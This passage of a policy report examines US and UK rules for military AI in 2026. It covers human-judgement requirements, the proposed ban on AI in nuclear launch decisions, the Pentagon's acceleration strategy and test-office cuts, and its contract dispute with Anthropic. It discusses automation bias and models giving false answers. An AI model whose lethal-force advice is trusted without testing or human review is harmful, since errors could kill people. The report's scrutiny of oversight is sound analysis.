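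For most autonomous weapons, the directive requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs to approve the weapon before formal development, and again before troops receive it. It doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work against an enemy who adapts. If later changes to the algorithms or targets mean the weapon no longer matches what the reviewers approved, it needs approval again. Supervised systems that defend bases and ships from sudden attack can skip the senior review. Patriot's automatic mode, which the US Army used in 2003, seems to fit that exemption. The Pentagon can also waive the directive's requirements, and AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* lists a provision on notification of such waivers.

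The directive excludes systems that aren't weapons. It therefore doesn't seem to cover a program that ranks campaign plans or proposes a building as a target for an officer to approve, even though the program's advice may determine who is killed.

Britain's equivalent, the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), does cover systems that give advice, such as logistics planners and tools that develop courses of action. It bases British policy on "meaningful human control", which people exercise through "context-appropriate human involvement". The second phrase comes from the ministry's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), which required such involvement in weapons that identify, select and attack targets.

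JSP 936 also comes close to requiring calibrated trust, because it says that confidence in a system must be in proportion to the reliance people place on it. Staff must label documents and images that AI helped to produce, as the ministry did for the foreword. Where AI advises an operator, staff should also identify other sources of the same information, which would show how much influence the AI has. JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and "should" for recommended ones, so staff have to apply the label but are only advised to identify the other sources, which an officer would need to check the advice.

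The ministry's cover note calls JSP 936 an "ideal end state", because many of the tools needed to apply it were still in development. According to the note, organisations that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to reach compliance.

Australia's partners use three wordings for the human judgement they require, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional education. Besides the American and British versions, NATO asks for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". All three rest on the same law of armed conflict, and none specifies how much judgement is enough. An "appropriate" review of a target could last an hour, or the 20 seconds an Israeli officer described for Lavender.

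In June 2026 the US Senate Armed Services Committee tried to set more specific rules in its draft of the annual defence bill. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), systems would have to let people supervise and stop them, give their controllers enough data to monitor them, and keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The Pentagon would also have to collect reports of failures and near misses. Those reports could provide evidence of errors that somebody caught in time, which accident inquiries lack.

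### Why nuclear launch is separate

The Senate draft would ban the use of AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties sought such a ban in 2023, and the American officials surveyed in 2026 supported this limit more than any other.

The inequality for deciding when a check is worthwhile helps to explain why. Suppose a mistaken launch would be a billion times as bad as the burden of a human check, and the check catches 90% of errors. Skipping the check would make sense only if the machine erred less than once in 900 million decisions. A tester would need about 2.7 billion trials without an error to show that, and nobody has records of real nuclear exchanges to test it on. Speed is also a weaker reason to skip the check than it is in missile defence, at least for countries with missile submarines at sea, because the submarines could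 still retaliate after an attack.

The ban would cover only the decision to launch. A separate bill from Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would prohibit using AI to help choose nuclear targets. The ban also would not guarantee that a human decides independently, because a president with ten minutes to respond to a warning may have little to go on except the software's assessment.

### The orders to move faster

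While senators were drafting limits, the administration was trying to remove them. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026) issued Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's AI Acceleration Strategy, a six-page memorandum based on the principle that "speed wins". In it, Hegseth told the Pentagon to treat moving too slowly as a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't do quite what people intend.

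The strategy set up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements that aren't in statute. The memorandum lists data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, testing, certification, contracting and hiring as areas where rules were delaying AI. It also told the Pentagon's AI office to get suppliers' newest models to users within 30 days of public release.

The strategy also launched seven "pace-setting projects". Their intended users were to give the first demonstrations within six months. One project, Agent Network, is meant to develop AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". This single project would extend the use of AI from scheduling and sorting to decisions about lethal force.

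*AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that the Pentagon missed the July deadline for the first demonstrations and had said nothing about the projects' status by mid-August. By then the strategy had given the board six months to waive rules, so the delay is evidence that rules weren't the only obstacle. The evidence is weak because the technology may have been harder than expected.

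Two other parts of the strategy could make it harder for the Pentagon to learn whether people trust AI. The strategy bases future funding mainly on how much people use a system and how much it helps their missions, which gives programme managers a reason to maximise log-ins. It also tells budget officials to review exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. Commanders may then include AI to protect their funding, so their use of it will be weak evidence that they trust it.

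Directive 3000.09 is department policy, not statute, so the board could apparently waive parts of it. The Senate draft would write the directive's review process into law, so the board could not waive it.

### Is process the obstacle or the reason for trust?

Hegseth argues that delay is also dangerous. He said the Pentagon now treated barriers to data sharing, testing and contracting as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The strategy adds that troops can't work with models that are "months or years old".

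He has a point about routine work. Suppose an old model makes errors in 5% of supply reports, and a new one probably makes them in 2%, but has a one-in-ten chance of making them in 10%. The new model's expected error rate is 2.8%, so switching at once is better than waiting six months for a full review. If the new model turns out to be worse, staff will soon notice the faulty reports and can switch back.

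British politicians have also complained that caution has slowed the adoption of AI. In January 2025, two months after JSP 936 appeared, the House of Commons Defence Committee reported a gap between the Ministry of Defence's rhetoric about AI and reality. According to TechInformed, the committee partly blamed a clash between the ministry's aversion to risk and the technology industry's willingness to fail fast. Emma Lewell-Buck, who chaired the inquiry, said that Britain "must move fast to avoid falling behind", according to WiredGov's *Defence Committee* (2025).

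Kane and Chaudhry accept that many of the Pentagon's barriers were overdue for removal. But they argue that rushed testing is self-defeating, because operators learn to distrust a model and work around it if nobody has worked out how it fails. The experiment with West Point cadets offers some support, since cadets changed their answers about half as often when told that an adviser was still being tested. So does Maven's start in Somalia, where operators disconnected software that didn't work well.

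But officers can bypass a system only if they have an alternative, and Maven has replaced many of the older systems. Kane and Chaudhry also warn of the opposite danger, that fluent answers with exact coordinates will make operators too deferential. They cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. It dates from 2025, so those rates are a poor guide to current models, but the wide range still shows why an average score is little help in predicting performance on a particular task.

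The two sides are partly arguing about different uses. The strategy sets the same 30-day target for an assistant that drafts emails and a tool that proposes strikes. That target suits the email assistant, because users see most of its mistakes, but not the strike tool. Staff may need months to find out that a new model is worse, and by then its errors may have killed people.

### The June memorandum and a new name

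On 5 June President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which replaced a Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security. Its four pillars are adoption, adaptation of commercial technology, assurance that systems are reliable and controllable, and accountability. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. The deadline passed in early September, and the Pentagon doesn't appear to have published a new version.

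Readers disagreed about what the memorandum meant. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a shift from putting governance first to putting adoption first. The civil-liberties group EPIC said in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum paid "lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) interpreted the memorandum, together with an executive order on AI security, as a sign of more caution. The text supports each reading because it calls for advanced models "without delay" and also for rigorous testing.

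The memorandum gave the Secretary of War, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to produce a joint strategy for managing AI risk and standard methods for testing. Kane and Chaudhry are therefore too harsh when they say it didn't identify who would be responsible for assurance. The memorandum also called for a national security test range for AI, but Kane and Chaudhry are right that it provided no money, since the test range depends on Congress appropriating funds.

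Trump also ordered federal agencies in September to call AI "super intelligence", and in November the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office became the Super Intelligence Office. Vincent (2026) reports in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* that the change did not reflect a new technical achievement or alter existing regulations. Nobody seems to have tested whether the name affects users, though the cadets' response to a description alone suggests that it could.

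The office's redesigned website names only two leaders. Vincent reports that Pentagon spokespersons wouldn't confirm who was running the Maven programme. An officer who finds a serious fault in Maven presumably has an internal contact, but Congress and outside suppliers find it harder to learn who is accountable. Savan Kong, a former Pentagon chief experience officer, said removing such information damages trust.

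### Testing with half the staff

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees trials of weapons under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to cut its staff and drop any work that the law didn't require. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the results.

| | Before the cuts | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised civilian positions | 89 | 30 | 45 |
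| Weapon programmes on the oversight list | 265 (2024) | 173 (2025) | – |

Even after partial rebuilding, the office had half as many positions as before. It removed about a third of the programmes from its list, but the number of programmes per position still rose from about 3.0 to 3.8. Staff told GAO they had taken on programmes in fields they didn't know. A stoppage on a support contract disrupted their access to test data for about two months, and they lost some of the secure rooms they needed for classified work.

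These staff had an interest in describing the cuts as harmful, but GAO concluded from its own review that the office's capacity for oversight had fallen, even though some processes had become simpler. Congress had asked the office to report on the effects within 60 days of a 2026 spending law, but the office hadn't done so by May, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. The Arms Control Association says the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds. The Senate draft would nevertheless make the office responsible for checking autonomous weapons.

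GAO's figures cover weapons in general, and the Pentagon has other testers, including some in its AI office, so the figures don't show how well anyone tested Maven or a particular language model. But the need for testing is growing. In May the Pentagon increased the number of companies that could supply advanced models for its most secret networks from one to eight, and Kane and Chaudhry say it didn't add evaluators or facilities to match.

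As a rough estimate, if eight companies each release four models a year, testers would have 32 new models to check. Showing that a model errs less than 1% of the time on one task takes about 300 trials without an error, or about 9,600 trials a year for all 32 models. If an expert spends half an hour marking each answer, that is work for nearly three people. Twenty tasks would take over 50 people, which is more than all the civilian positions left in the test office. Computers can mark many routine answers, such as fuel totals, but they can't easily mark a campaign plan.

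Better methods could save some of this work. In December 2025, GAO made 13 recommendations on weapon testing, including involving testers earlier and asking users for their views throughout. The Pentagon fully accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one.

### Data that staff can't reach or shouldn't believe

The strategy sets deadlines to overcome barriers to data. If part of the Pentagon refuses the AI office's request for data, it has seven days to justify the refusal to an under secretary. Each organisation also had 30 days to hand over a catalogue of its data. The Pentagon had already ordered such catalogues in May 2021, so the new deadline suggests that the earlier order hadn't been enough.

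Sharing data doesn't by itself make it accurate. In the Minab case, an analyst had noted the change in another tool, and linking that tool to the target database might have exposed the wrong entry. But giving more programs access to the uncorrected database would have spread the error further.

Even officials who praise Maven admit to large gaps. Cameron Stanley, who heads the renamed office, told a conference in September that the Pentagon was very good at tactical uses of AI, but not at understanding "the entire data architecture", as Harper reports. He wanted to link military logistics to procurement and to suppliers' own records, so that planners could prepare for a war lasting six months. A commander might trust an algorithm to forecast missile stocks but still lack the forecast, because nobody has yet joined up the records it needs.

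### Secure computers and people to run them

Computing is mostly a barrier for leaders who already want AI. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon technology official, called it "one of our biggest challenges". Harper reports him as saying that the Pentagon can't train a model on classified data in a commercial data centre. The Pentagon has asked Congress to fund AI Arsenal, a programme that would build data centres that the government owns and contractors run. It also wants computers in important regions and portable ones near the fighting.

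These plans would help a headquarters that can't get enough computing power for a tool it trusts. A unit with its own computers could also keep using AI after an enemy cut its link to the United States, but the plans wouldn't make the AI's advice more accurate.

A headquarters short of staff may lack the engineers to keep a useful system running or the trained users to tell when to doubt one. A GAO report described by FEDweek found that the Pentagon hadn't assigned responsibility for defining and identifying its AI workforce. Without knowing who does AI work, a department can't easily tell which skills it lacks.

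The 2026 orders responded with hiring plans, special pay, an AI curriculum and a reserve of outside experts. The curriculum is supposed to cover AI's limitations as well as its uses. That is sensible, though the West Point study found no sign that knowing more about AI protected people from automation bias.

Buying AI also takes expertise. GAO examined 13 AI purchases at four federal agencies, including the Pentagon. Officials told GAO that they had difficulty finding experts, protecting the government's data, testing early and continuously, and working out what AI would cost. GAO recommended that the agencies require staff to collect the lessons from each purchase systematically, and all four agreed. Without such a record, each purchasing team may have to rediscover the same problems.

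The Department of War Office of Inspector General's *Project Announcement* (2026) said in June that investigators would follow up on earlier recommendations about AI. It contains no findings, so it does not show whether the Pentagon has acted on them.

### Who answers for a mistake

The American and British rules all leave responsibility with people. The June memorandum holds commanders accountable for protecting constitutional rights when they use AI, and JSP 936 requires organisations to clearly establish human responsibility for each system. These rules settle who is responsible in principle, but they do not help an officer judge a system's advice.

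Language models make accountability harder to establish. Michael Perry, a US Air Force officer, calls their reasoning "untraceable" in *Trust but Verify* (2026). He asks who would be responsible if a model's recommendation led to strategic failure, and argues that leaders need a clear answer before they embrace such systems. An officer may trust a model and believe its plan is the best one, but still reject the plan because she couldn't explain her choice to an inquiry.

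Audit records can also push a commander to accept a machine's recommendations. The Senate draft's records of how systems choose targets would be valuable to investigators. But if a commander overrules a recommendation to strike and the target later kills her soldiers, the record will show that the machine was right. She may find it safer to approve the next recommendation. Investigators could reduce that pressure by judging whether her decision was reasonable given what she knew, instead of whether the machine turned out to be right.

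The January strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" language into contracts for AI services within 180 days, so that suppliers couldn't forbid uses that the law permits. This gives commanders more freedom and leaves the government to decide which lawful uses are unwise.

### The Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, centred on that contract language. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March 2026 the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against an American technology firm. It designated the company a supply-chain risk.

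The government distrusted Anthropic, Claude's supplier, because it feared the company might interfere with a tool that troops depended on. Anthropic wasn't willing to rely on the government's assurance that it would use Claude lawfully. Doubts about Claude's advice weren't the issue, since Central Command was using the model during the war with Iran.

Each had a reasonable concern. A commander can't plan a campaign around software that a company might restrict halfway through. A company that thinks its model is too unreliable to choose targets by itself has good reason to say so, and the Pentagon's own directive requires extensive testing before such use. Part of the trouble was vocabulary. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) points out that nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The two sides could therefore have signed a ban on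 them and still argued about what it covered.

The June memorandum turned the government's concern into policy. It says no company should be able to disable, degrade or materially change an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. Agencies must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, subject to waivers of up to a year.

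The courts have reached different conclusions under different laws. In August a federal court in California found that one designation of Anthropic was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one, accepting the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November.

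The majority's reasoning could apply to other suppliers, because any company that updates a model can change how it behaves. Having eight suppliers protects the Pentagon if one withdraws, but it doesn't stop a bad update from any of them. Replacing a model also creates work that contracts don't show. Analysts who had spent a year learning where Claude tended to go wrong would have to learn the weaknesses of its replacement, possibly during a war.
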